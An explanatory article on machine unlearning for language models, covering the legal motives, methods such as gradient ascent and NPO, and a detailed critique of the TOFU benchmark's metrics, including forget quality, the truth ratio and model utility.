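# Fictitious, continual and real-world unlearning: three ways to test whether a language model has forgotten

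## What unlearning asks of a language model, and the three test settings

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For a large language model, which produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, that knowledge might be the details of a private person's life, the text of a novel, or advice on making a biological weapon. The model should keep everything else it knows. Much of the research concerns how to tell whether unlearning has worked, since nobody can inspect a model's billions of parameters and see whether a given fact is still there.

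### Why people want deletion, and why developers don't just retrain

The best-known reason to make a model unlearn something is privacy law. Under Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can require an organisation to erase personal data about them on several grounds, for example if they have withdrawn consent or the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. The organisation has one month to tell the person what it has done about the request and can extend that by two more months, according to *CHAPTER III*, the copy of the law on the website of Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD).

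The Irish data protection authority in effect asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across countries, whether the regulation can apply to a trained model itself. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data cannot always count as anonymous. A model qualifies only if the chance that someone could extract the data from it, or obtain the data through queries (on purpose or by accident), is insignificant.

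In *TOFU*, a benchmark for unlearning, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) have in mind a private individual who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, but about whom a model can still answer questions. They set aside presidents and pop stars because it is hard to say what forgetting a president would mean, and because public figures have less need to be forgotten.

Copyright is the other common motive for unlearning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give the Harry Potter books as an example of text that a model might reproduce from memory. Musicians worry that models might reproduce their songs too, and Houghton (2026), in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, examined AI firms' claim that they can remove music from a model after training.

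Deleting the offending data and retraining the model is not a realistic way to handle each unlearning request within a deadline of one or three months. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, point out that a full training run for today's large models often costs too much, and that by the time a model is in use, its owner may no longer have complete access to the original data. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, add that even a developer with the money and the data would struggle to find every passage related to what the model should forget.

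### The data sets, and two standards of forgetting

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a small amount of new data) on questions and answers about three novelists. One of them is Carmen Montenegro, an invented author from TOFU who writes historical fiction. Montenegro asks the developer to make the model forget her.

The questions and answers about Montenegro are the forget set, $D_F$. The data on which the model should keep its performance are the retain set, $D_R$. Within what the model should keep, the part that most resembles the forget set is the neighbour set: here, the questions about the other two novelists, which have the same form and the same sort of answer. Knowledge of world capitals is further away. The neighbours deserve their own name because a method that weakens "Montenegro writes historical fiction" may well weaken "the other novelist writes romance"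 along with it. (Usage varies. In TOFU the retain set consists entirely of neighbours, and Yuan and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably for that reason.)

The developer starts with the target model, which was trained on data about all three novelists. The developer also trains a retain model in the same way, but without Montenegro's data.

Exact unlearning requires a model that is indistinguishable from the retain model. Since training involves chance, *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, states the condition in terms of distributions. The unlearning procedure must produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Retraining meets the condition trivially. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) reduces the retraining needed. The developer splits the data into separate shards at the outset and trains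 one model on each, so a deletion request requires retraining only the model whose shard held the data. With ten equal shards, that is about a tenth of the work, but the developer has to train and maintain ten models, each trained on a tenth of the data. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, treats this trade-off as the reason to look for a less strict standard. SISA must also be set up before training, so, as Lizzo and Heck (2026) point out in *Unlearning in LLMs*, it doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

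Approximate unlearning asks only for something close to the retain model. The usual formal version comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Write $U$ for the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure and $R$ for the one that comes out of retraining. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-indistinguishable from retraining if, for every set $T$ of possible models,

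$$\Pr[U \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R \in T] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U \in T] + \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, this is the same as exact unlearning. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, any outcome is at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. Alkhatib and colleagues note that proofs of this kind exist mainly for simple cases such as linear models, so for language models researchers rely on testing.

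They also argue that closeness to a retrained model is the wrong goal. A small change in a network's parameters can produce a large change in its outputs, so a guarantee about parameters ensures little about behaviour. A model can also reproduce copyrighted content it was never trained on, in which case even perfect retraining would not resolve the complaint. They would rather have a statistical bound on how often the model emits the unwanted material. This is close to how the EDPB frames anonymity, which depends on how likely someone is to get the data out. Unlike a bound on outputs, though, the retain model gives testers an actual example of a model that never had the information, which they can compare with the unlearned model.

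No retain model is available for most deployed language models. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore settle for the working goal that the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set and should preserve all other content. They also distinguish a request to forget particular texts from a request to forget an entity, such as a person. Researchers usually turn a request about a person into a request about texts by writing a set of questions and answers about that person. A method that works on those questions may not have removed facts that no question covered.

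### The standard methods

The methods most relevant here all fine-tune the target model but differ in the loss, the quantity that fine-tuning minimises. Let $p_\theta(a \mid q)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to answer $a$ after question $q$. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it. Ordinary training minimises $-\log p_\theta(a \mid q)$ for correct answers, which makes them more likely.

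Gradient ascent (GA) flips the sign on the forget set:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D_F}\big[\log p_\theta(a \mid q)\big].$$

Minimising this makes Montenegro's true answers less likely. Developers hope that running training backwards on her data will undo what training forwards did. But the logarithm has no lower bound. Once the probability of an answer is down to one in a million, the developer has presumably got what they wanted, but the loss keeps falling as the probability drops to one in a billion, and then one in a trillion. Zhang and colleagues show for a simple classifier that the push on an already forgotten example does not fade, so the parameters keep moving at a steady rate, which changes the model's other abilities too. They call the outcome catastrophic collapse.

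One remedy is to add a term that holds the model in place on the retain set. Two are common. The first is the ordinary training loss:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D_R}\big[-\log p_\theta(a \mid q)\big].$$

The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D_R}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid q)\big)\big],$$

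where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The first term ties the model to the right answers about the other two novelists. The second ties it to whatever the original model would have predicted about them, mistakes included. Yuan and colleagues write the divergence in the order above, whereas Maini and colleagues put the original model first; the two orders penalise different kinds of drift, so "the KL term" is not quite one thing across papers. Adding a retain term to gradient ascent gives the combinations that Yuan and colleagues label GA+GD and GA+KL. (GD stands for gradient descent. Maini and colleagues call the first combination "gradient difference".)

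Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed, changes the forget loss itself. It starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. NPO keeps only the worse half and treats every answer in the forget set as a bad one:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(a \mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

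The 1 inside the logarithm gives the loss a floor at zero. To see what it does during training, compare the gradients. NPO pushes each example in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push by a weight

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, the two models agree, so $W$ is 1 and NPO is the same as gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ falls to about 0.02 by the time an answer has dropped to a hundredth of its original probability, and NPO barely lowers it further. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight at that point is still 0.77, and it reaches 0.02 only after the probability has fallen by twenty orders of magnitude. A forty-token answer falls that far if each token's probability drops by a factor of about three. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the slowdown disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove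 for a logistic model that the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO. All of this depends on $p_{\text{ref}}$ staying fixed, which becomes an issue when deletion requests repeat.

Refusal training takes another route. The developer replaces each answer in the forget set with a refusal $r$ drawn from a list $D_{\text{IDK}}$ of a hundred variants of "I don't know" and then trains as usual:

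$$L_{\text{IDK}} = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim D_F,\; r\sim D_{\text{IDK}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid q)\big],$$

normally with a retain term on top. The true answer does not appear in this loss. Nothing in it pushes directly against "historical fiction", so the fact may survive underneath the refusal. A related method uses the full DPO loss, with the refusal as the better answer and the true one as the worse.

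### Untargeted and targeted methods

Yuan and colleagues sort these methods by whether the developer decides what the model should now say about Montenegro. Gradient ascent and NPO are untargeted because they make the old answer unlikely without specifying a new one. Refusal training and DPO are targeted because the developer chooses the new answer.

The argument for leaving the answer open is that the retain model doesn't refuse either. It wasn't trained on anything about Montenegro and will probably guess, so a method that aims to match it should produce guesses. Yuan and colleagues find this goal unattractive because nobody can predict what the ideal retain model would say. A fluent false statement about a real person could also do harm, since other people may believe it and the person may have to reveal the truth to correct it. A refusal avoids these problems and is easier for users to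 understand. But questions about the neighbours, the other two novelists, look nearly the same as questions about Montenegro, so a model that learns to refuse questions about Montenegro can easily learn to refuse those too.

They propose an untargeted method and a targeted one. The untargeted method, ME, pushes the model's next-token predictions on the forget set towards a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, as if the model had never learned anything. The targeted method, IDK+AP, adds a retain term that keeps the original answers to neighbouring questions more likely than a refusal.

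### Measuring an answer

ROUGE-L recall, one of two basic scores that recur throughout the literature, compares the model's output with the correct answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order (gaps allowed) and divides its length by the length of the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is the ten-word sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that gives the same sentence with "Romance" at the end matches eight of the ten words and scores 0.8, although it is wrong. A model that replies "Her books are historical fiction" is right but scores 0.2. So a model can answer correctly and still score low on the forget set, and a middling score may reflect only a familiar sentence pattern.

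Answer probability skips the generated text and asks how likely the model finds the correct answer. Long answers have tiny probabilities simply because they multiply many numbers below one, so Maini and colleagues normalise for length:

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a four-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 it comes to 0.52. Yuan and colleagues say that they follow this definition, but the formula they print is the arithmetic mean, which gives 0.70 for the same answer. The geometric mean reacts much more sharply when a model loses the one token that carries the fact, so it is worth checking which version stands behind a number before comparing it across papers.

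Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data, typically by looking for signs such as an unusually high probability for that exact wording. If the test still identifies the forget set after unlearning, traces of that data remain in the model, regardless of how the model answers questions.

### Three settings

Fictitious unlearning tests whether a method can return a model to the state of never having learned something, when the tester knows exactly where the model learned it. The tester invents people, teaches them to a model by fine-tuning, and then tries to remove some of them. TOFU, which uses invented authors, is the standard case. Because these people appear nowhere in pretraining (the first, much larger round of training on general text), the tester can easily make a retain model by fine-tuning the same base model again without the forget set. No other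 setting gives so clean a comparison. The drawback is that the model learned the facts recently, from a small and tidy data set, and the tester gives the method the complete forget set. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right data to forget is itself a hard problem.

Continual unlearning tests whether a method still works after repeated use. Real requests would arrive over time, so each one after the first starts from a model that earlier deletions have already altered, and small losses can add up. The retain set also shrinks, since the developer can no longer use a deleted author's data to help keep the rest of the model's behavior unchanged. Yuan and colleagues knew of no benchmark for this in language models, and they made one by splitting TOFU into a series of requests.

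Real-world unlearning tests whether a model can forget facts it learned in pretraining. The tester has no access to the training data, and the same fact may have appeared in many documents. There is no retain model to compare with. The tester has to build a forget set, for example by questioning the model about real people and collecting its answers, and then judge forgetting by the model's answers after unlearning. RWKU, a benchmark on famous people, also belongs to this setting.

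Yuan and colleagues tested the same family of methods in all three settings. They used a Llama 2 model for the first two and a Llama 3 model for the third (both from Meta), so a difference in results between the invented authors and the real people could come from the model as well as the setting.

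## TOFU: forgetting invented authors

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, twenty for each author. In its three tasks, an unlearning method has to remove two, ten or twenty of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) from a model fine-tuned on all 200. The benchmark dates from 2024, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely used tests of unlearning in language models.

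### Making up two hundred people

Maini and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the whole data set. They first tried a simple prompt that left the details to the model, and the fifty authors it produced were much too alike. Most were born in the 1970s, many of them in 1975, and August birthdays were oddly common. Their book titles often used the words "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". Most had been to university and wrote in a "magical" style, and none had written a self-help book.

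GPT-4 presumably picked up these habits in pretraining, and other models trained on similar text may well share them. If a model can guess that an unfamiliar author was born in 1975, a right answer doesn't show that it learned anything from TOFU, or that it retained anything after unlearning.

For the final version, Maini and colleagues therefore specified each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in the prompt. They also supplied words for the book titles, which they took at random from real books in a data set from Goodreads, a book-review site. GPT-4 only had to make up a name and an award and then write the twenty questions and answers. They told it to include the author's full name in every question and to write answers that could stand on their own. The resulting authors are far more varied, though a little mechanical. For example, Carmen Montenegro's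 father was an optometrist, and her mother "worked as a Waiter/Waitress".

Fine-tuning on these answers works well. Over five passes through the data, Llama-2-7B's ROUGE score on samples from the data set rises from 0.3640 to 0.9849. The score of Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft, rises from 0.4399 to 0.8693.

The scores before fine-tuning are well above zero because ROUGE gives credit for wording that an answer shares with its question. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports ROUGE scores of 0.38 to 0.40 for retain models on questions about the forgotten authors. An unlearning method that drives the score to zero has therefore gone further than forgetting requires.

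### What invention makes possible

Because the authors are invented, the tester knows which twenty answers the model learned about Montenegro from and how many times it saw them. A fact that survives unlearning can't have come from an overlooked document. The retain model also takes little compute to train. For the 1% task, it needs one more round of fine-tuning, on the other 3,960 questions and answers, and Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics processors.

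An unlearned model and a retain model will never give identical answers, and neither would two retain models trained with different random seeds. TOFU therefore compares how much more probability each model assigns to true statements about the forgotten authors than to false ones.

### The truth ratio

A low ROUGE score on the questions about Montenegro shows that the model has stopped giving the answer it learned. The model may still assign "historical fiction" a higher probability than any other genre, and someone could then extract the fact by asking differently. Maini and colleagues designed the truth ratio to detect this. For each question, they had GPT-4 write one paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in a similar form. Montenegro's paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one of the wrong answers replaces "Historical Fiction"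 with "Romance".

Write $\tilde a$ for the paraphrase and $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_5$ for the wrong answers. The truth ratio is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by the probability of the paraphrase, with every probability normalised for length:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Suppose the target model gives the paraphrase a normalised probability of 0.60 and the five wrong answers 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. The wrong answers average 0.10, so the ratio is 0.10 / 0.60, or about 0.17. A retain model has not been trained on the correct answer, historical fiction, so it might give the paraphrase 0.30 and the wrong answers an average of 0.30, for a ratio of 1. A higher ratio on the forget set therefore indicates less knowledge.

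The truth ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning on one exact sentence makes that sentence unusually likely, and unlearning may only reverse this. Suppose that after unlearning, the original sentence is so unlikely that the model never produces it, but the paraphrase still has a probability of 0.40 and the wrong answers average 0.08. Judged by ROUGE, the model would appear to have forgotten, but the truth ratio is 0.20, almost the same as before unlearning.

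Length normalisation makes single ratios hard to interpret. Suppose the right and wrong sentences each have twelve tokens and differ only in the one that names the genre. The model gives the right genre a probability of 0.9 and each wrong one 0.001, so the true sentence is 900 times as likely as any false one. But the normalised ratio is the twelfth root of 0.001 / 0.9, which is 0.57. A model can thus give the right answer a high probability and still have a ratio fairly close to the "ignorant" value of 1. An ignorant model's ratio won't be exactly 1 either, since a wrong genre may happen to suit the author's name better than the right one. This is why TOFU sets no threshold for the ratio and compares the whole spread of ratios with a retain model's.

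### Model utility

The truth ratio also goes into the score for what the model should have kept. Maini and colleagues test this on three sets of questions at increasing distances from the forgotten authors: the other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. On each set they take three measurements:

- the probability of the correct answer, which for real authors and world facts is its share of the total probability of several choices, as in a multiple-choice test;
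- ROUGE-L recall;
- one minus the truth ratio, or zero if the ratio is above one.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results $m_1, \dots, m_9$:

$$\text{MU} = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/m_i}.$$

A single very bad result lowers the harmonic mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average. If eight of the measurements are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is still 0.72, but the harmonic mean is 9 / (10 + 20) = 0.30. A method that badly damages the model's knowledge of real authors therefore can't make up for it by doing well on everything else.

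Even a model that has lost nothing has a utility well below 1. The Llama 2 target model scores about 0.62 in Ji and colleagues' tests. The side effect of length normalisation is probably part of the reason, because a truth ratio of 0.57 contributes only 0.43 to the mean, however confident the model is. Utility scores therefore make more sense as a fraction of the target model's score.

### Forget quality

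For the forget set, the tester calculates the truth ratio of every question twice, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain model. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at or below $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the retain model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test looks for the value of $x$ at which these shares differ most:

$$D = \sup_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|.$$

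If 80% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.7 but only 60% of the retain model's are, and this is the largest gap at any threshold, $D$ is 0.2. The test then gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU uses this p-value as the forget quality. Unlike in most significance tests, a high value is good, because it means the test found no clear difference between the unlearned model and one that never saw the authors. A model usually passes if its forget quality is above 0.05.

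Maini and colleagues considered several alternatives. Student's t-test and the Wilcoxon test compare averages or medians, which can be the same for two models even when their ratios are spread quite differently. Raw probabilities vary between retain models that differ only in their random seed. A machine-unlearning competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 used a more thorough comparison, but it required training more than 500 copies of a model, which is infeasible for large language models.

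The KS test has a drawback of its own. In the formula that Maini and colleagues give, two samples of sizes $n$ and $m$ count as different at significance level $\alpha$ if

$$D > \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{\alpha}{2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}.$$

Here both samples have the same size, the number of questions $N$ in the forget set, so the second square root is $\sqrt{2/N}$. The p-value is the level at which the two sides are equal. Squaring both sides and solving for $\alpha$ gives

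$$p = 2e^{-ND^2}.$$

(If this comes to more than 1, the p-value is 1.) The number of questions is in the exponent. Take three unlearned models, one for each of TOFU's tasks, and suppose that each has the same gap of 0.2 from its retain model:

| Task | Questions | Forget quality at a gap of 0.2 | Largest gap that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (2 authors) | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5% (10 authors) | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
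| 10% (20 authors) | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

The three models resemble their retain models equally well, yet one passes comfortably and the other two fail, the last by a factor of more than 200,000. The test is working as a significance test should, detecting smaller differences when it has more data. The problem is using the p-value as a score, because TOFU counts a failure to find a difference as success, and a test with only forty questions can easily miss a fairly large difference.

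Something very like this happens with real models. Ji and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on Llama 2 and reported a forget quality of 0.40 on the 1% task, 0.05 on the 5% task and 0.0000000008 on the 10% task. It looks as if the method breaks down completely as the number of authors grows. Working backwards through the formula, the gaps were roughly 0.20, 0.14 and 0.23. The gap on the 10% task was only slightly larger than the one on the 1% task, and the 5% model was the closest of the three to its retain model, although its score was an eighth of the 1% model's. (Gradient ascent did break down on the 10% task, but the evidence for that is its model utility, which fell to zero.)

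Researchers can therefore use forget quality to rank methods on the same task, but it is little help in judging whether a method works better on two authors or on twenty. Some researchers no longer feature it prominently. *Revisiting the Past* (2025), which proposes another unlearning method, moves forget quality to an appendix on the grounds that it is "highly sensitive" and often very low.

### Checking the test on models with a known history

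Maini and colleagues also ran the test on pairs of models for which they knew what the result should be, and some of the results were as expected. Retain models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data were compared on authors that were in none of their training sets, and the p-values were 0.77 or more. On the forget set, the test easily distinguished the target model, which had been trained on the forgotten authors, from every retain model. The number of questions again had a large effect, with a p-value of 0.0005 on the 1% task and about $10^{-19}$ on the 10% task before any unlearning. On questions that both had been trained on, the test did not distinguish the target model from the retain models, with p-values of 0.90 and above.

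Two other checks went less well. The original Llama 2 was not trained on any of the invented authors, so Maini and colleagues expected a high p-value when they compared it with the retain models on the forget set. They got 0.165 on the 1% task, but 0.03 on the 5% task and 0.003 on the 10% task. They present these results as confirming their expectation, but by the 0.05 standard the original model fails two of the three tasks. A likely explanation is that the retain model learned the usual form of TOFU answers from the thousands it was trained on, which affects its probabilities even for authors it wasn't trained on. Maini and colleagues also expected a high p-value for a model with random weights, but its results were about as bad as those of the target model, which was trained on all the authors.

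So a low forget quality doesn't prove that the model still remembers anything. It shows only that the model's preferences differ from those of a model fine-tuned on all the other authors, and forgotten knowledge is just one possible source of such a difference. (Maini and colleagues warn of errors in the other direction too, since a model reduced to gibberish can score well.)

### The 2024 baselines

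Maini and colleagues tried four methods on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5: gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent plus the ordinary training loss on the retain set, gradient ascent plus a KL term on the retain set, and refusal training, which they call preference optimization. Each ran for five passes through the forget set. To keep computation in proportion to the size of the request, they limited each method to as many retain-set examples as there were in the forget set.

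None of the methods produced a useful model that passed. On the 1% task, model utility held up well, but forget quality never rose above 0.01 on Llama 2 and was even lower on Phi-1.5. Maini and colleagues extended the training to ten passes with Phi-1.5, but no method scored above 0.05. This was also the easiest task to pass by accident, because with forty questions a model can pass despite a large gap.

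On the two larger tasks, some models reached a high forget quality, but by then they were useless. Asked about the future of Raven Marais, another of the invented authors, a Llama 2 model wrote, after two passes with the KL method, "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running..." Methods with a retain term did better than plain gradient ascent, though some were unstable. Their utility fell sharply at first while forget quality rose, and then both drifted back as the retain term took effect.

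*OFMU* (2025) introduces another unlearning method and compares it with plain gradient ascent. On the 5% task, gradient ascent had a higher forget quality than the new method, but its model utility was 0.00, compared with 0.65 for the new method on Llama 2.

When Maini and colleagues used gradient ascent with the ordinary retain loss to remove ten invented authors from Llama 2, ROUGE also fell steeply on the other invented authors, at almost the same rate as on the forgotten ones. Answers about real authors worsened less, and answers about world facts hardly changed. In other runs, performance collapsed on all of these together. The ordering in the first case suggests that the model stores knowledge of different authors in much the same place or form, so removing one author does the most damage to knowledge of similar authors.

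Maini and colleagues trace this to a conflict with how machine learning normally works. Training methods are supposed to generalise from one example to similar ones. Removing a single biography requires the opposite, a change that applies only to Montenegro. They are therefore not surprised that a model may get questions about Barack Obama wrong after unlearning some invented biographies.

### What later methods reach

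These were simple baselines chosen in 2024, and later methods have outperformed them. Even the 10% task can now be passed without ruining the model.

Ji and colleagues reverse the problem by training a small assistant model to remember the forget set and to be as uninformative as possible about everything else. To answer a question, the system subtracts the assistant's token scores from the target model's. On questions about Montenegro, this lowers the right answer's score. On other questions the assistant's scores are flat, so subtracting them changes little. Forget quality came to 0.99, 0.73 and 0.48 on the three tasks, with utility still at 0.62. The target model's weights don't change, so they still contain the knowledge, and the assistant has to run for every answer.

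This result depended on training data that closely resembled the test. Ji and colleagues gave the assistant paraphrases of the true answers and altered, false versions of them, which are the two kinds of sentence used to calculate the truth ratio. Without these additions, forget quality on the 10% task was 0.0000001. Paraphrases alone raised it to 0.51. Still, this isn't simply training for the test, because covering several wordings of a fact is sensible anyway, and the same additions made the older methods worse.

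*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) changes the model's weights and concentrates on the words that carry information, which are few in the sentence about Montenegro's parents. The method, entropy-guided token weighting (ETW), acts most strongly on tokens where the model's prediction is spread over many possibilities, such as "Opt" at the start of "Optometrist", and leaves predictable tokens mostly alone. On the 10% task it reached a forget quality of about 0.32 with a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and 0.47 with a three-billion-parameter one, and lost less than 4% of the original utility. With Llama-2-7B it failed, with a forget quality of 0.01, while NPO reached 0.47 and lost 6% of utility.

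Other recent methods have a more mixed record. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, train a small set of added parameters and steer the changes away from the directions in which the model represents the retain set. They accepted only models that kept at least 95% of their utility. Their best version on Llama 2 passed the 1% task, with a forget quality of about 0.2, and the 10% task, with 0.08, but failed the 5% task, with 0.000004. The number of questions partly explains this pattern. The gap was about 0.24 on the 1% task and 0.26 on the 5% task, but the 1% task has only forty questions, too few to expose a gap of that size. The model came really close to its retain model only on the 10% task, where the gap was 0.09. On Phi-1.5, the same method passed only the 1% task.

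Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, also restrict their changes to directions that the retain set hardly uses. They report the best forget quality on the 1% task among the methods they compare, but their scores are 0.054 on Phi-1.5 and 0.027 on Llama 2, and only the first passes. On the 5% task, every method they tested scored below 0.000001. A table that marks the best result in bold can therefore hide the fact that it fails the test.

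The competition itself is hard to pin down. Three papers ran gradient ascent and NPO on Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters and reported these values of forget quality:

| Method | Reported by | 1% task | 5% task | 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Ji and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Gradient ascent | *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* | 0.007 | 0.07 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
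| Gradient ascent | Wang and colleagues | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | not tested |
| NPO | Ji and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| NPO | *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| NPO | Wang and colleagues | 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | not tested |

On the 5% task, NPO passes easily in Ji and colleagues' run but fails by thirteen orders of magnitude in Wang and colleagues' run. Wang and colleagues' model kept most of its utility, but its ROUGE score on the forgotten authors was still 0.58, well above the retain model's 0.40, so training had evidently not gone far enough. Ji and colleagues trained for ten epochs and reported the one with the highest forget quality. ROUGE had fallen to 0.16 and utility from 0.62 to 0.19, so their model passed the test but was of little use. They also report lower NPO scores on the 1% task than those originally published, which they attribute to the random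 seed.

A model changes throughout an unlearning run, and researchers choose which version's score to publish. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* uses the settings with the best combination of forget quality and utility, which is perhaps why its NPO results look so much better. But calculating forget quality requires a retain model, and a developer who had one could use it instead of unlearning.

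Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) took this into account in *OpenUnlearning*, a software framework where TOFU is now maintained and which shares some of TOFU's authors. They tried 27 settings for each of eight methods and chose among them without using a retain model. They then ranked the methods by a combined score for forgetting, utility and resistance to membership inference. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, came first with 0.53, close to the retain model's 0.58. NPO scored 0.15. It kept nearly all the model's utility and made the forgotten answers harder to recover than they are from the retain model, but it did very badly on membership inference, where a method loses points for behaving too differently from a retain model as well as for remembering. Dorna and colleagues add that combining the same scores differently produces a very different ranking.

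## How far TOFU's scores can be trusted

A model reduced to gibberish can get a high forget quality, because it may assign similarly low probabilities to true and false sentences, much as a retain model does. Maini and colleagues reply that forget quality is paired with model utility, and that such a model has very low utility.

The reply works for a model that has collapsed completely. (Such a model may not pass anyway. The one with random weights didn't, probably because its ratios are all close to 1, while a retain model's are more spread out.) But model utility isn't measured on the forget set, so a model that writes nonsense about Carmen Montenegro and normally about everything else would not lose any utility.

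Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, give an example of a nonsense answer that scores well on the forget set. They ran gradient ascent on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and then asked it about the parents of Takashi Nakamura, an invented author whose father was a mechanic and whose mother was a florist. The model kept repeating the word "always". Its answer probability, ROUGE score and truth ratio (rescaled so that zero means no preference for the truth) were all 0.00, the best possible result on each. Dorna and colleagues address this by adding a fluency score to utility, using a classifier that checks the model's answers about the forgotten authors for gibberish.

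### The retain model's own answers

Forget quality rewards a model for behaving like the retain model, so it matters how the retain model behaves. Yuan and colleagues took a retain model for the 10% task, asked it about the twenty authors it had never seen, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. GPT-4o judged 74% of them to be hallucinations, meaning they contradicted the true answer. For example, the retain model described Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, a civil engineer, as a "renowned makeup artist" and her unemployed mother as a research scientist. The judge's instructions were not to count admissions of ignorance as hallucinations, so the other 26% may include some of those as well as lucky guesses.

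An unlearned model that matched this standard perfectly would therefore invent answers about three-quarters of the time. Yuan and colleagues add that a person who had asked for deletion couldn't tell whether a partly wrong answer came from the unlearning or from the ordinary unreliability of language models. They prefer refusals, but Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built an unlearning benchmark called BLUR, point out that a stock refusal doesn't match what a retrained model would say and may itself reveal something about the deleted data. For example, if a model answers questions about 180 authors but refuses to discuss another 20, a user could easily guess that those 20 had asked to be removed.

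The retain model's invented answers also share much of their wording with the true answers, with an average ROUGE score of 0.4082. Llama 2 already scored 0.3640 before any training on TOFU, so learning the form of the answers from 3,600 other examples seems to add only about 0.04. Since the target model scores 0.98, the useful range of ROUGE on the forget set runs from about 0.4 to 1. A drop from 0.98 to 0.45 therefore covers more than nine-tenths of the distance to the retain model's score, even though it only roughly halves the ROUGE score.

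### Yuan and colleagues' measures

Yuan and colleagues add three measures to ROUGE, answer probability and the truth ratio, each meant for a kind of failure that ROUGE misses.

Token entropy detects repetition. One model, asked where to find the Eiffel Tower, correctly placed it in Paris and then went on "Its work as a work work work work". ROUGE recall is a perfect 1, because the correct answer is just "Paris" and the output contains it. Let $f(w_i)$ be the share of the output made up by the distinct token $w_i$, and $n$ the total number of tokens. Then

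$$\text{TE} = \frac{-\sum_i f(w_i)\log_2 f(w_i)}{\log_2 n}.$$

This measure is 1 if all sixteen tokens are different, and 0.63 if eight are different and the other eight are one repeated token.

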